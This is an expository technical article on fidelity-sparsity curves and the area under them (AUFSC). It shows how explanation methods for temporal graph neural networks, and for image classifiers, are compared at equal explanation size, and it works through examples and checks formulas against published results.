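# Fidelity-sparsity curves and the area under them: comparing explanation methods at equal explanation size

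## What an explanation is, and how its fidelity and size are measured

An explanation method takes one prediction from a trained model and picks out the parts of the input that the prediction depends on. Researchers judge the result by its fidelity, roughly how much the selected parts matter to the model's output, and by its size. Larger selections usually score better on fidelity, so papers often plot fidelity against size and compare methods by the area under the curve. Much of the recent work deals with temporal graphs, which are records of who interacted with whom or what, and when.

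*CoDy* (Gomm, Qu and Färber, 2025) gives a small example. Students at a university post on the forums of a social network, and a model predicts that Student B will post on the Math 2 forum. Student B had posted on Math 1, Student A had posted on Math 1 and Math 2, and both had posted on History 1. An explanation would identify which of these posts led the model to its prediction.

### Events, target model and candidate set

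Each post is an event. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (Sussek and Heindorf, 2026) represents an event as a tuple (u, v, t, x), where u is the source node (Student B), v is the destination node (the Math 1 forum), t is the timestamp and x is a vector of features. A temporal graph is a list of such events in time order.

The target model, whose predictions need explaining, is here a temporal graph neural network, which reads the list of events and estimates whether some future event will happen. Two common designs are TGAT and TGN. TGAT applies attention to a node's earlier events. TGN also has a memory, which *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks via Memory Backtracking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a vector for each node that the network updates whenever the node takes part in an event and uses, along with recent events, to make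 predictions. The model outputs a logit, a real number that a sigmoid function turns into a probability. A positive logit counts as a "yes".

Gomm and colleagues test their method on forum data with 33,720 interactions. In principle, any subset of the interactions before the predicted event could be its explanation, but there are far too many subsets to try, so explainers choose from a smaller candidate set. Gomm and colleagues build theirs by taking the events within k hops of the nodes in the predicted event, where k is the number of layers in the network, and keeping only the most recent, up to a cap. A cap of 64 still leaves the explainer 2⁶⁴ subsets, about 18 quintillion, to search among.

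Because of this narrowing, an explanation cannot include an event outside the candidate set, even if the model relied on it. This is a concern with TGN, because an old event can still affect a node's memory vector. Liu and colleagues point out that two established explainers for temporal graphs, T-GNNExplainer and TempME, hold the memory vectors fixed and so assign no importance to the events that produced them.

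### Factual and counterfactual explanations

A factual explainer looks for a part of the input that is sufficient to reproduce the prediction. In Gomm and colleagues' example, the factual explanation for Student B lists all five posts, which form a chain connecting B to Math 2 through A. A counterfactual explainer looks for a small change to the input that alters the prediction. In this example, the change is to remove B's post on Math 1, without which the model would not have predicted the post on Math 2.

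Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, tied factual reasoning to sufficiency and counterfactual reasoning to necessity. An explanation is sufficient if the model makes the same prediction from the explanation alone. It is necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation is removed from the input. Neither property is a good guide by itself. The entire input, for example, is always sufficient but explains nothing. Tan and colleagues show how each falls short using a model that labels molecules as mutagenic, where the real cause is a nitrobenzene structure (a benzene ring with an NO₂ group attached). Factual reasoning finds that structure plus some unneeded edges from other carbon rings. Counterfactual reasoning finds only three edges, which are enough to break the structure when removed but are far from all of it.

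"Necessary" is weaker here than in ordinary speech. It means that deleting the whole set changes the prediction, so the set may include events that don't contribute to the change. A prediction can also have several counterfactual explanations, or none.

The fidelity measures below assume that inputs are changed by deletion, but there are other ways to change them. In *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations*, Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues (2022) count any altered input that receives a different prediction as a counterfactual. In *From Explanations to Interventions*, Yu and Ha (2026) edit past events until the model selects an alternative specified in advance.

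### Two versions of fidelity

Write G for the full history behind a prediction, X for the explanation, and G∖X for the history without the explanation. Let ŷ(·) be the label that the model predicts from a given input, and let 1(·) equal 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. Over N explained predictions, Gomm and colleagues define:

fid+ = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ 1( ŷ(Gᵢ∖Xᵢ) = ŷ(Gᵢ) )

fid− = (1/N) Σᵢ 1( ŷ(Xᵢ) = ŷ(Gᵢ) )

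Fid+ is the share of predictions that change when the explanation is removed, and fid− is the share that stay the same when only the explanation is kept. Tan and colleagues had earlier introduced the same two quantities as the probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency.

The other version replaces labels with the model's confidence. In their taxonomic survey, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, write P(·) for the probability that the model gives to its original label, and average the drop:

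fid+ = (1/N) Σᵢ ( P(Gᵢ) − P(Gᵢ∖Xᵢ) )

fid− = (1/N) Σᵢ ( P(Gᵢ) − P(Xᵢ) )

The versions can score the same deletion differently. In an invented example, the model gives Student B's Math 2 post a logit of 2.0, which is a probability of 0.88. If deleting the Math 1 post lowers the logit to −0.5, the label flips, and this prediction adds 1 to the label count and 0.50 to the sum of probability drops. If the logit falls only to 0.1, the label count doesn't change, but the sum of probability drops still increases by 0.36. Measuring the drop in logits gives different results again. A fall from 6 to 4 is then as large as a fall from 2 to 0, although it lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982.

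The choice of score can reverse a ranking of explainers. Sussek and Heindorf use several scores for how the model's output changes when it is given only the explanation. One is −|P(G) − P(X)|, where P here is the predicted probability of the event, and its best possible value is zero. Another is the change in the logit towards the true label, which can rise well above zero if the explanation makes the model more confident than the full history did. On a dataset of Wikipedia edits, taking all explanation sizes together, T-GNNExplainer came first of four explainers on the logit score and last on the absolute one. The absolute score is closer to what fid− is supposed to measure, since an explanation that inflates the model's confidence does not reproduce the original prediction.

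Papers also differ on whether a higher or lower fid− is better. In the survey by Yuan and colleagues, fid− is a loss, so lower is better, and it can be negative. An explainer called SubgraphX reached −0.11 on graphs made from tweets, because the model was more confident on the selected part than on the whole. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) uses labels but also defines fid− as a loss, the share of predictions that change, and then reports 1 − fid− in its results. PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, follows the *GraphFramEx* definition in its function *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*. A value of 0.1 from that function is the same result as 0.9 from Gomm and colleagues' formula. From here on, fid− means the version in which higher is better.

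Fidelity also depends on two further choices. The first is whether to measure agreement with the model's own prediction or with the true label, a distinction made by Amara and colleagues. The two differ whenever the model is wrong. The second is how to remove an event. Deleting it may disconnect the graph, so Sussek and Heindorf also run a variant that replaces each deleted event with an average one, with mean features and a mean time gap. This keeps the nodes connected, but the model's input still shows that they interacted.

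### Measuring size

Sparsity, the usual measure of size, is the number of events in the explanation divided by the number of candidates, averaged over the explained predictions:

sparsity = (1/N) Σᵢ |Xᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

where Cᵢ is the candidate set. An explanation of 3 events out of 30 candidates has a sparsity of 0.10, and lower means smaller. This is the formula of Gomm and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues subtract the fraction from one, as do Gui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *FlowX*, so that the same explanation has a sparsity of 0.90 and higher means smaller. That second convention fits the everyday meaning of "sparse" better, but the first is common in work on temporal graphs, and sparsity below always means the share selected.

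| Work | What fid− measures | Better | Sparsity of 3 events out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomm and colleagues | Share of labels that stay the same | Higher | 0.10 |
| Sussek and Heindorf | Minus the absolute change in probability | Higher | 0.10 |
| Liu and colleagues | Absolute change in probability | Lower | 0.10 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Drop in accuracy or probability | Lower | 0.90 |
| Gui and colleagues | Drop in probability | Lower | 0.90 |

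Sparsity also depends on the number of candidate events. Three events give a sparsity of 0.10 with 30 candidates but about 0.05 with 64. Liu and colleagues divide by every event before the prediction, so their sparsity is close to zero when the history is long. Explanations with equal sparsity contain the same number of events only if their candidate sets are the same size.

### Explainers that rank and explainers that return a set

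Some explainers give every event a score. *TempME* (Chen and Ying, 2023) scores temporal motifs, which are small recurring patterns of events. Sussek and Heindorf compute each event's Shapley value, which is the average change in the model's output from adding that event, over all possible orders of adding the events. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) defines a relevance score for each event. An evaluator can then sort the events by score and keep the top 3, the top 10 or any other number. These explanations nest, so the top 3 events are always among the top 10.

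Other explainers, such as T-GNNExplainer and the counterfactual search of Gomm and colleagues on temporal graphs, return one set and no ranking, so the evaluator has little control over size. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, had this problem with the explainers SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer, and instead compared samples whose explanations happened to have similar sparsity. Trimming the set afterwards doesn't solve the problem for counterfactuals. If the smallest set that flips a prediction has four events, then any three of them leave the label unchanged, and the label version of fid+ for that prediction drops from 1 to 0.

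In an intermediate approach, the user fixes the size beforehand and the explainer searches for the best set of that size. Liu and colleagues do this because the events with the highest individual scores may not form the best set. Contributions add up in the logit, but the probability is a nonlinear function of the logit.

### One score for both kinds of fidelity

Since an explanation can be sufficient without being necessary, and the reverse, Amara and colleagues proposed a characterization score that combines the two. It is a weighted harmonic mean. With equal weights, and with fid− in its higher-is-better form, it becomes

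char = 2 · fid+ · fid− / (fid+ + fid−)

A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. Tan and colleagues use the same formula under another name. In their results on the mutagenic molecules, the counterfactual method CF-GNNExplainer gave explanations that were necessary in 96% of cases and sufficient in 7%. The ordinary average of those figures is 52%, while the harmonic mean is 14%.

This formula does not include size, so the whole history can get a perfect characterization score for some predictions, even though it is the least informative explanation possible. The whole history reproduces every prediction, so fid− is 1. If the model answers "no" to an empty history, deleting the whole history flips every "yes", so fid+ is also 1 for those predictions. *GStarX* (2022) addresses this by multiplying the fidelity from deletion by the share of the graph left out of the explanation, which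 makes that term zero when the explanation is the whole graph.

### Why fidelity needs a size beside it

The loophole is the extreme case of a general tendency. Deleting more of the input usually moves the prediction further from its original value, and keeping more usually holds it closer. Gui and colleagues observe both effects. As explanations shrink, fid+ tends to fall and the loss form of fid− tends to rise. There are exceptions because some events count against the prediction, and also deleting one of them can restore the original label.

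Differences in explanation size complicate the comparison in Tan and colleagues' results on the molecules. GNNExplainer, a factual method, was preset to 15 edges, and its explanations were sufficient in 97% of cases and necessary in 72%. CF-GNNExplainer, whose explanation size was not preset, averaged 7.7 edges, and its explanations were sufficient in 7% of cases and necessary in 96%. Its lead on necessity is convincing, because it flipped more predictions while deleting about half as many edges. The 90-point gap in sufficiency is much harder to interpret. Part of it surely reflects what each method was built to find, but GNNExplainer also had about twice as many edges with which to reproduce the prediction, and the two effects cannot be separated using these figures. Tan and colleagues' own method, CF², reached 100% sufficiency and 97% necessity with an average of 14.95 edges, so size cannot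 explain its lead over GNNExplainer.

Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing fidelity only at the same level of sparsity, for example by having every method select the same percentage of the input. However, Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) caution in their experimental survey, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, that the same sparsity can affect inputs differently. For example, a tenth of the events may contain everything one prediction depends on but miss most of what another depends on.

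## How the curve is drawn and what its area measures

An explanation's size is given here as its sparsity, from 0 for no events to 1 for the whole candidate set. Comparing explainers at a single sparsity requires choosing one, and the choice can change which explainer ranks higher. A fidelity-sparsity curve shows fidelity at many sparsities, and the area under the fidelity-sparsity curve (AUFSC) summarizes it in one number. Researchers draw the curve in two ways, and the resulting areas measure different things, though papers often give them the same name.

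### The swept curve

A swept curve works best with an explainer that ranks events, because the evaluator has to cut every explanation to each size in turn. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ST-TGExplainer*, describe the procedure for fid−:

1. The explainer scores the candidate events for each prediction, and the evaluator sorts them by score.
2. The evaluator fixes a grid of sizes. Chen and colleagues use 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.002, which makes 151 sizes.
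3. At each size s, the target model receives only the top share s of the events, and the evaluator records whether it predicts the same label as before.
4. The share of predictions that keep their label is the height of the curve at s.
5. A sum over the grid approximates the area.

For fid+, only step 3 changes. The evaluator removes the top events, runs the model on the rest and records whether the label changes.

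Every prediction counts at every size, so the area divided by the width of the size range is the average height of the curve, which is the expected fidelity at a size picked uniformly at random. Over the full range, a size of 0.9 counts as much as a size of 0.05, although few people would want an explanation that contains 90% of the events.

All rankings of the same candidates produce curves with the same endpoints, so the explainer affects only the path between them. At size 0 nothing has been removed, so fid+ is 0. At size 1 every ranking selects the whole candidate set.

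A fid− curve can start well above zero, because some predictions match the model's answer to an empty history. This is partly why a poor explainer can have a large area. In Chen and colleagues' results, random selection scored 87.79% on a dataset of votes in the Canadian parliament, where the best explainer scored 96.88%. On a dataset of messages between students, random selection scored 53.56% and the best explainer 96.04%. An area near 90% is therefore a good result on the student messages but close to chance on the parliamentary votes.

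### The cumulative curve

An explainer that returns one set of events has no ranking to cut. Gomm and colleagues compare several such explainers, and they plot a curve that leaves each explanation at the size the explainer chose:

1. The explainer runs once on each prediction and returns a set of events.
2. The evaluator records the size of the set and whether it succeeds, by changing the label when removed (fid+) or preserving it when kept alone (fid−).
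3. For each size limit t between 0 and 1, the evaluator counts the successful explanations no larger than t and divides by the number of predictions, including those for which the explainer failed.
4. The area under these shares, from 0 to 1, is the AUFSC.

This curve never falls as the limit rises, since a success that fits within a limit of 0.2 also fits within 0.5. At a limit of 1 it reaches the method's overall fidelity, so the curves of different methods usually end at different heights.

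The two procedures can give different areas for the same ranking. Suppose an explainer ranks ten candidate events for one prediction. Removing the top two flips the label, removing the third as well restores it, and the label stays restored until the top six are gone, after which it remains flipped. A swept curve counts this prediction as a success from size 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.6 to 1, which gives an area of 0.5. If the explainer instead returns the top two events as its explanation, the cumulative curve counts a success from 0.2 onwards, which gives an area of 0.8.

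Both answers are valid. The swept curve measures success when an explanation must have a given size, while the cumulative curve allows any size up to a limit, since someone who would accept five events loses nothing by receiving two. If an evaluator always picks the shortest successful cut of each ranking, the cumulative area is at least as large as the swept area, because a ranking that succeeds when cut at size t has a shortest successful cut no larger than t and so also counts as a success on the cumulative curve at t.

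### One name for both

The phrase "area under fidelity-sparsity curve" was in use for temporal graphs by 2023, when *Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework* (Xia et al.) introduced T-GNNExplainer and reported improvements of up to about 50% in the area under the curve. Gomm and colleagues use the abbreviation AUFSC for the area under a cumulative curve. Li, Wang and Yan (2025), in *GRExplainer*, use it for a swept curve. At each sparsity level, they select edges or nodes by importance score and measure fid+, then integrate over the levels.

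Chen and colleagues report both kinds of area. They call their swept area ACC-AUC, and in an appendix they add AUFSC, which they credit to Gomm and colleagues and describe as integrating fidelity across sparsity levels, a description that fits either curve. All sixteen of their AUFSC figures for PGExplainer and T-GNNExplainer are identical to figures that Gomm and colleagues had published. But Gomm and colleagues obtained theirs by explaining a TGN, and the heading of Chen and colleagues' table names GraphMixer, a different temporal graph neural network. If Chen and colleagues swept their own explainer's rankings to get its AUFSC figures, the table combines areas from two kinds of curve as well as from two target models.

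### What the cumulative area rewards

The cumulative area has a simple formula, which is derived here from the published definition. Let zᵢ equal 1 if the explanation of prediction i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let sᵢ be its size. With N predictions, the height of the curve at limit t is

F(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ · 1(sᵢ ≤ t)

A successful explanation of size 0.2 adds nothing to the curve below 0.2 and adds 1/N from there to 1. It therefore contributes a strip of height 1/N and width 0.8. An explanation of size sᵢ contributes a strip of width 1 − sᵢ, and adding up the strips gives

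AUFSC = ∫₀¹ F(t) dt = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ (1 − sᵢ)

The area under the curve is an average over all predictions, in which a successful explanation counts as one minus its size and a failed one counts as zero, whatever its size. It equals overall fidelity multiplied by one minus the average size of the successful explanations. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen prediction has a successful explanation no larger than a randomly chosen size limit.

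The formula determines how much finding more explanations counts relative to finding smaller ones. One additional success of size 0.5 increases the area as much as shrinking five existing successes by 0.1 each. This weighting comes from integrating over all size limits from 0 to 1 with equal weight, and nothing about explanations in general makes it the right one.

When explanations are already small, their exact size hardly affects the area. Halving an explanation from 0.10 to 0.05 raises its credit only from 0.90 to 0.95, although the reader has half as many events to look at. Gomm and colleagues tested counterfactual explainers on TGN that returned, on average, a tenth of the candidates or less, and they note that the results for fidelity and AUFSC largely overlap. This is expected from the formula, because the area for such explainers is at least about nine tenths of their fidelity unless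 the successful explanations are much larger than the failed ones.

For fid−, the formula also has a loophole for empty explanations. If the model answers "no" to an empty history, an explanation with no events preserves every "no" prediction. Its size is 0, so it earns the full credit of 1 each time.

### An example with five predictions

Suppose two methods each explain the same five predictions. Method A succeeds on three of them, with explanations of size 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10. Method B succeeds on four, with sizes 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Their areas over the full range are

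A: (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.90) / 5 = 0.56

B: (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.52

Method B explains more predictions, but A has the larger area because its explanations are much smaller. If the evaluator stops at a size of 0.3, each success counts only for the distance between its size and 0.3. Method A's area is then (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20) / 5 = 0.14. Only B's smallest explanation is below 0.3, so B's area is 0.10 / 5 = 0.02.

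| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Final fidelity | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Area from 0 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Area from 0 to 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Area from 0 to 0.3, divided by 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.07 |

All four rows cover the same ten attempts at an explanation, but B is ahead by a third in the first row and behind by a factor of seven in the third.

### Checking the formula against published results

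Gomm and colleagues write that they integrate the fidelity-sparsity curve to obtain AUFSC, but they don't give the limits of integration. Readers can check the formula above against their results for PGExplainer, a factual explainer originally built for static graphs, which they ran at a fixed sparsity of 0.2. If every explanation has size 0.2, each success contributes 0.8, so each area should equal the corresponding fidelity times 0.8. For correct predictions on the messages dataset, fid− is 0.49, which gives 0.49 × 0.8 = 0.392, and the reported AUFSC− is 0.39.

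| Predictions explained | fid+ × 0.8 | Reported AUFSC+ | fid− × 0.8 | Reported AUFSC− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, correct | 0.024 | 0.02 | 0.392 | 0.39 |
| Messages, incorrect | 0.080 | 0.08 | 0.608 | 0.61 |
| Forums, correct | 0.032 | 0.03 | 0.352 | 0.35 |
| Forums, incorrect | 0.040 | 0.04 | 0.672 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia, correct | 0.040 | 0.03 | 0.696 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia, incorrect | 0.104 | 0.11 | 0.544 | 0.54 |

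Ten of the twelve areas agree with the formula within rounding. The 0.104 counts as agreement because the published fid+ of 0.13 could be as high as 0.135, which gives 0.108. Both areas for correct Wikipedia predictions are lower than the formula gives. An average size of about 0.23 among the successes would account for both, but the reported average is 0.20, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

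The agreement is close enough to rule out some alternatives. Integrating only to 0.3 would have given about 0.05 for the first fid− entry, and joining the origin to the point at 0.2 with a sloping line would have given 0.44. However, the check cannot show whether the evaluators divided by the number of predictions or by the number of explanations within the limit, because PGExplainer's explanations are all the same size and both methods would give the same areas. Gomm and colleagues describe the plotted score as "cumulative", which suggests division by the number of predictions.

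T-GNNExplainer sets the size of each explanation itself, and using its average size in the formula reproduces the reported area less closely. For correct predictions on the forums dataset, its fid− of 0.57 and average size of 0.29 would give an area of 0.40, but the reported area is 0.36. The formula needs the average size of only the successful explanations, while the published average includes the failures. The reported area implies that the successful explanations averaged about 0.37. It makes sense that these were larger, since keeping more events usually makes it easier to preserve a prediction.

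### Where the integration stops

With an upper limit u, the area under the cumulative curve is the average of zᵢ · max(0, u − sᵢ). Dividing by u rescales it to run from 0 to 1. A successful explanation then scores 1 − sᵢ/u if it is smaller than u, and 0 otherwise. For example, a successful explanation of size 0.15 scores 0.5 when u is 0.3 and 0.85 when u is 1.

In the five-prediction example, A wins at every limit. With a small change to B, reducing the size of its largest explanation from 0.5 to 0.2, the winner would depend on the limit. B's area over the full range would then be 0.58, above A's 0.56, but its area up to 0.3 would be only 0.04, well below A's 0.14. The two areas would be equal at a limit of 0.9.

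Dividing the area by the range doesn't change the ranking of methods that share a range, but it changes the score, and papers don't always mention it. Chen and colleagues define their area as a sum of heights times step widths from 0 to 0.3. That sum can't exceed 0.3, but they report values as high as 97.49%, so they must have divided by the range. Li and colleagues define theirs as an integral up to a limit that can be anything up to 1, with no division. A perfect label-based curve would score 0.3 under their formula if the limit were 0.3, and 1 if the limit were 1.

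The direction of the sparsity axis also matters when the area covers only part of the range. *Detecting Complex Multi-step Attacks with Explainable Graph Neural Network* (2024) uses AUFSC to evaluate explanations of network attacks. It defines sparsity as the size of the explanation divided by the size of the graph but then treats increased sparsity as an improvement, which would fit the opposite definition. This confusion does not affect the area over the full range, since reversing the axis only mirrors the curve. It is serious over part of the range, because the interval from 0 to 0.3 covers the smallest explanations under the paper's stated definition but explanations containing at least 70% of the input under the opposite one.

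Some explainers cannot cover a common range of sparsity. *Transitivity Recovering Decompositions* (2023), a paper on fine-grained image recognition, compares explainers whose explanation sizes the evaluator cannot fully control, and plots them over only approximately similar ranges. Such curves can reasonably be compared where their ranges overlap, but comparing their total areas would partly favor whichever method covers the wider range or the sizes where fidelity is easier to achieve.

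### How fine the grid is

A swept area is a sum over a grid of sizes, so it contains some error. Chen and colleagues multiply the height at the start of each step by the step's width. On a rising curve, this underestimates the area by at most the step width times the total rise. With steps of 0.002 and a range of 0.3, the error after dividing by the range is at most 0.007. With steps of 0.02, the spacing in *TempME*, the same rule could be off by up to 0.067. The trapezoid rule, which draws a straight line between neighbouring points, would halve that bound. These are worst cases that require the whole rise to fall within one step or at the worst place in every step, but gaps between competing explainers are often only a few points.

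A finer grid doesn't always add information. Explanations consist of whole events, and the longest history that Chen and colleagues tried for their own model has 60. The largest size on the grid, 0.3, is then 18 events, so the 151 sizes produce at most 19 different explanations of a prediction, including the empty one. A history of 20 events allows at most seven. At a size of 0.02, an explanation drawn from 20 events would contain 0.4 of an event, so the evaluator has to round to none or one. The choice of rounding affects the part of the curve for the smallest explanations.

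Straight lines between points also fit a cumulative curve poorly, because the curve rises in jumps. Calculating the area exactly does not require a grid, because the formula uses the size of each explanation directly.

### Labels, probabilities and logits

With label fidelity, every height on the curve is a share of predictions, so the area is easy to interpret. Chen and colleagues choose labels for this reason, arguing that the range of the fidelity score in T-GNNExplainer varies so much between datasets and target models that areas based on it may not be comparable. However, label fidelity doesn't measure changes in confidence that don't cross the threshold.

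Probability fidelity also reflects those changes, but a drop in probability always lies between −1 and 1, so the area over a sparsity range no wider than 1 does too. Logits have no bounds, so a few predictions with very large changes can dominate the average. When Sussek and Heindorf replaced deleted events with average ones in the Wikipedia dataset, T-GNNExplainer had an area of 3.70 on the logit score, compared with 0.38 for the runner-up.

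The bounds can reveal a mismatch between a paper's formula and its results. Li and colleagues describe fid+ as a change in prediction probability, but their results include a fid+ of 1.777 and areas as low as −2.653. Neither is possible if the model outputs probabilities. They note that target models may output either probabilities or logits, so these figures are probably in logits.

Percentage improvements are unreliable for scores that can be near zero or negative. On data from an online education platform, Li and colleagues report that their method improved fid+ by 35,440% when explaining a TGN. The score rose from 0.005 to 1.777, and the percentage is so large mostly because the starting score was near zero. They also report a 283.1% gain in area for TGAT on the same data, where the area rose from −0.178 to 0.326. With a worse baseline of −0.4, the same final area would have been a gain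 of only about 180%, even though the increase would have been larger. The absolute differences, 1.772 and 0.504, don't have this problem.

The cumulative curve also causes problems when scores aren't labels, because it gives a prediction zero until the limit is large enough to include its explanation. This is sensible when zero means failure, but when the score is minus the absolute change in probability, zero is the best possible score. A method would then do best by returning no explanation within the limit. Negative scores also reverse the effect of size. A harmful explanation with a score of −0.5 would reduce the area by 0.45 at a size of 0.1, but by only 0.05 at a size of 0.9. Swept curves avoid these problems because they measure every prediction at every size.

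### Curves that cross, fall or stay flat

If one curve is above another at every size, it has the larger area over any range, and the area adds little to what the plot shows. The area is most needed when curves cross, but it also hides the most then, because it doesn't directly show which method suits a particular need. In the five-prediction example, A's curve is higher at sizes below 0.4, the curves meet at 0.4, and B's is higher from 0.5 on. A suits someone who can read only a few events, and B suits someone who needs an explanation for as many predictions as possible.

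Li and colleagues report each method's best fid+ at any size alongside the area. The two sometimes rank methods differently, because a method can have the best single point but a much worse average. On a network of trust ratings between Bitcoin users, GNNExplainer had a higher peak than their own method (0.624 against 0.620) but a smaller area (0.148 against 0.159). On Reddit data with a TGN, their method had a higher peak than TempME (0.073 against 0.029) but a much lower area (−2.308 against −0.714). Li and colleagues also stopped training their explainer once its AUFSC no longer improved, which somewhat favours it in comparisons by AUFSC.

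Swept curves can also fall as explanations grow. *TempME* reports that fidelity on Wikipedia first falls and then rises with size when the target model is TGAT, but rises throughout for TGN and GraphMixer. Sussek and Heindorf found a similar sharp drop for all the explainers they tested, and traced it to the target model. The TGAT implementation fills empty places in a node's list of neighbours with artificial events whose values are all zero. Attention normally gives these events little weight, but when deleting events leaves a node with no real neighbours two steps away, the model has only the artificial ones to use. The drop disappeared when the researchers replaced deleted events with average ones, and it did not occur in models that use only neighbours one step away. Low fidelity in the dip therefore partly reflects how the model handles a depleted graph, and the area under the curve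 combines this effect with the quality of the explanations.

A flat curve may mean that the explainer produces no explanations of those sizes. T-GNNExplainer's curve in the same study stayed flat up to a size of about 0.8. Its implementation considers only 20 randomly chosen events per prediction and leaves all the others in the explanation, so even its smallest explanations are very large. The area up to 0.3 would not measure how well it chose among those 20 events, and the area over the full range mostly penalizes it for the size of its explanations.

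### Averaging before or after integrating

An evaluator can average fidelity over predictions at each size and then integrate the resulting curve, or compute an area for each prediction and then average the areas. The two results are the same if every prediction has a score at every size on a common grid, because sums can be taken in either order. They can differ if some predictions have no explanation at certain sizes and the evaluator leaves them out of the average there. The group of predictions being averaged then changes with size, which may account for part of the curve's rise or fall.

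Computing an area for each prediction shows how much the areas vary. Liu and colleagues instead report averages and standard deviations at each explanation size. One of their scores measures how far the model's output distribution moves when the model receives only the explanation, so lower is better. On Wikipedia at a size of 0.02, their method averaged 0.059 with a standard deviation of 0.113, and TempME averaged 0.103 with a standard deviation of 0.216. Both standard deviations are about twice the average. The difference between their method and the runner-up was statistically significant at sizes of 0.02 and 0.04 but not at 0.06. Of all their comparisons on this score, 77% were significant.

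A single area would combine the scores at these sizes and hide where the evidence is weaker. The separate standard deviations are also not enough to calculate the area's uncertainty. Scores at neighbouring sizes come from the same predictions, so they tend to be high or low together, and the calculation also requires the correlations between them.

The order of averaging matters more when the curve shows a ratio, because a ratio of averages generally differs from an average of ratios.

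### The ratio curve in PyTorch Geometric

PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity_curve_auc* calculates the area under such a ratio. The documentation credits the curve to Amara and colleagues and gives its height as

f(x) = fid+ / (1 − fid−)

The library defines fid− as a loss, so the denominator is fid− in the higher-is-better form used elsewhere in this reference. The function therefore divides necessity by sufficiency, so lower sufficiency raises an explanation's score.

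Suppose two explainers both have a fid+ of 0.6 at every size, but one preserves 90% of predictions and the other 30%. Their ratios are 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 and 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, so the worse explainer has three times the area over the full range. The characterization score, which is in the same module, ranks the better explainer higher, at 0.72 compared with 0.40. If a user supplied a version of fid− where higher is better, the ratio would reward sufficiency, but it would grow without limit as sufficiency approached 1.

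PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* shows that the function raises an error if fid− equals 1 at any point on the curve, to avoid dividing by zero. Under the library's definition, this happens when the explanations at that point preserve no predictions. With the higher-is-better version, it would happen when they preserve every prediction. The function applies the trapezoid rule to any ascending horizontal-axis values the user supplies and doesn't divide the area by their range. Over sizes from 0 to 0.3, the two explainers above would score 0.20 and 0.60.

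## Benchmarks that force equal sizes on images, text and static graphs

Comparing explanations at equal size began in research on image classifiers. The evaluator takes each method's ranking of the pixels, removes the same number of pixels for every method, and repeats this at many sizes. Researchers later adapted the procedure to text and to static graphs, which have no timestamps. The swept curve for temporal graphs is computed the same way, with events in place of pixels.

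### Removing and adding pixels

An explanation of an image classifier is often a heatmap, which scores every pixel by its contribution to the prediction. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, tested heatmaps in a way that doesn't depend on how convincing they look. They overwrote the regions of an image one at a time, starting with the region the heatmap ranked highest, and recorded the classifier's score after each step. A good heatmap makes the score fall quickly. Only the order of the regions matters, so a method gains nothing by marking half the image as important.

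Samek and colleagues use the area over the curve as their summary measure, which reflects the average fall from the original score. They tested three kinds of heatmap on three large image collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network and divides the output score among the pixels, did better than a gradient-based method and deconvolution. They point out that a gradient shows which small changes to the image would alter the score, not which pixels support the current prediction.

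Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned the idea into two tests. In the deletion test, the evaluator removes pixels in order of importance and plots the probability of the predicted class against the share removed. A smaller area under the curve is better. In the insertion test, the evaluator adds pixels to an empty or blurred image in the same order, and a larger area is better. Deletion corresponds to a swept fid+ curve turned upside down, so over the full range its area is the original probability minus the area under the probability version of fid+. Insertion corresponds to fid−, since the model receives only the selected pixels.

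The two tests need different replacements for missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image because shapes pasted onto a plain background can mislead the classifier. An oval patch, for example, may look like a balloon. For deletion they use a constant color, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

The RISE paper's own explainer, also called RISE, runs the classifier on many randomly masked copies of an image and scores each pixel by how confident the classifier is when that pixel is visible. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), which extends the deletion and insertion tests to models that predict numbers, mentions an image from the RISE paper whose classification changes after about 4% of its pixels are removed.

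A method can do well on one test and poorly on the other. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports these areas on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Method | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.033 |
| LRP | 0.28 | 0.014 |
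| DeepLIFT | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.029 |

RISE has a clear lead on insertion, but its deletion area is about three times that of LRP and DeepLIFT. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests this is because a heatmap that spreads importance widely adds useful secondary detail early in the insertion test, while a sharply focused one does better at deletion. The paper favors deletion because the altered images in that test start out close to the original, whereas those in insertion start far from it. But this advantage shrinks as more of the image is deleted, because the last images are almost entirely blank.

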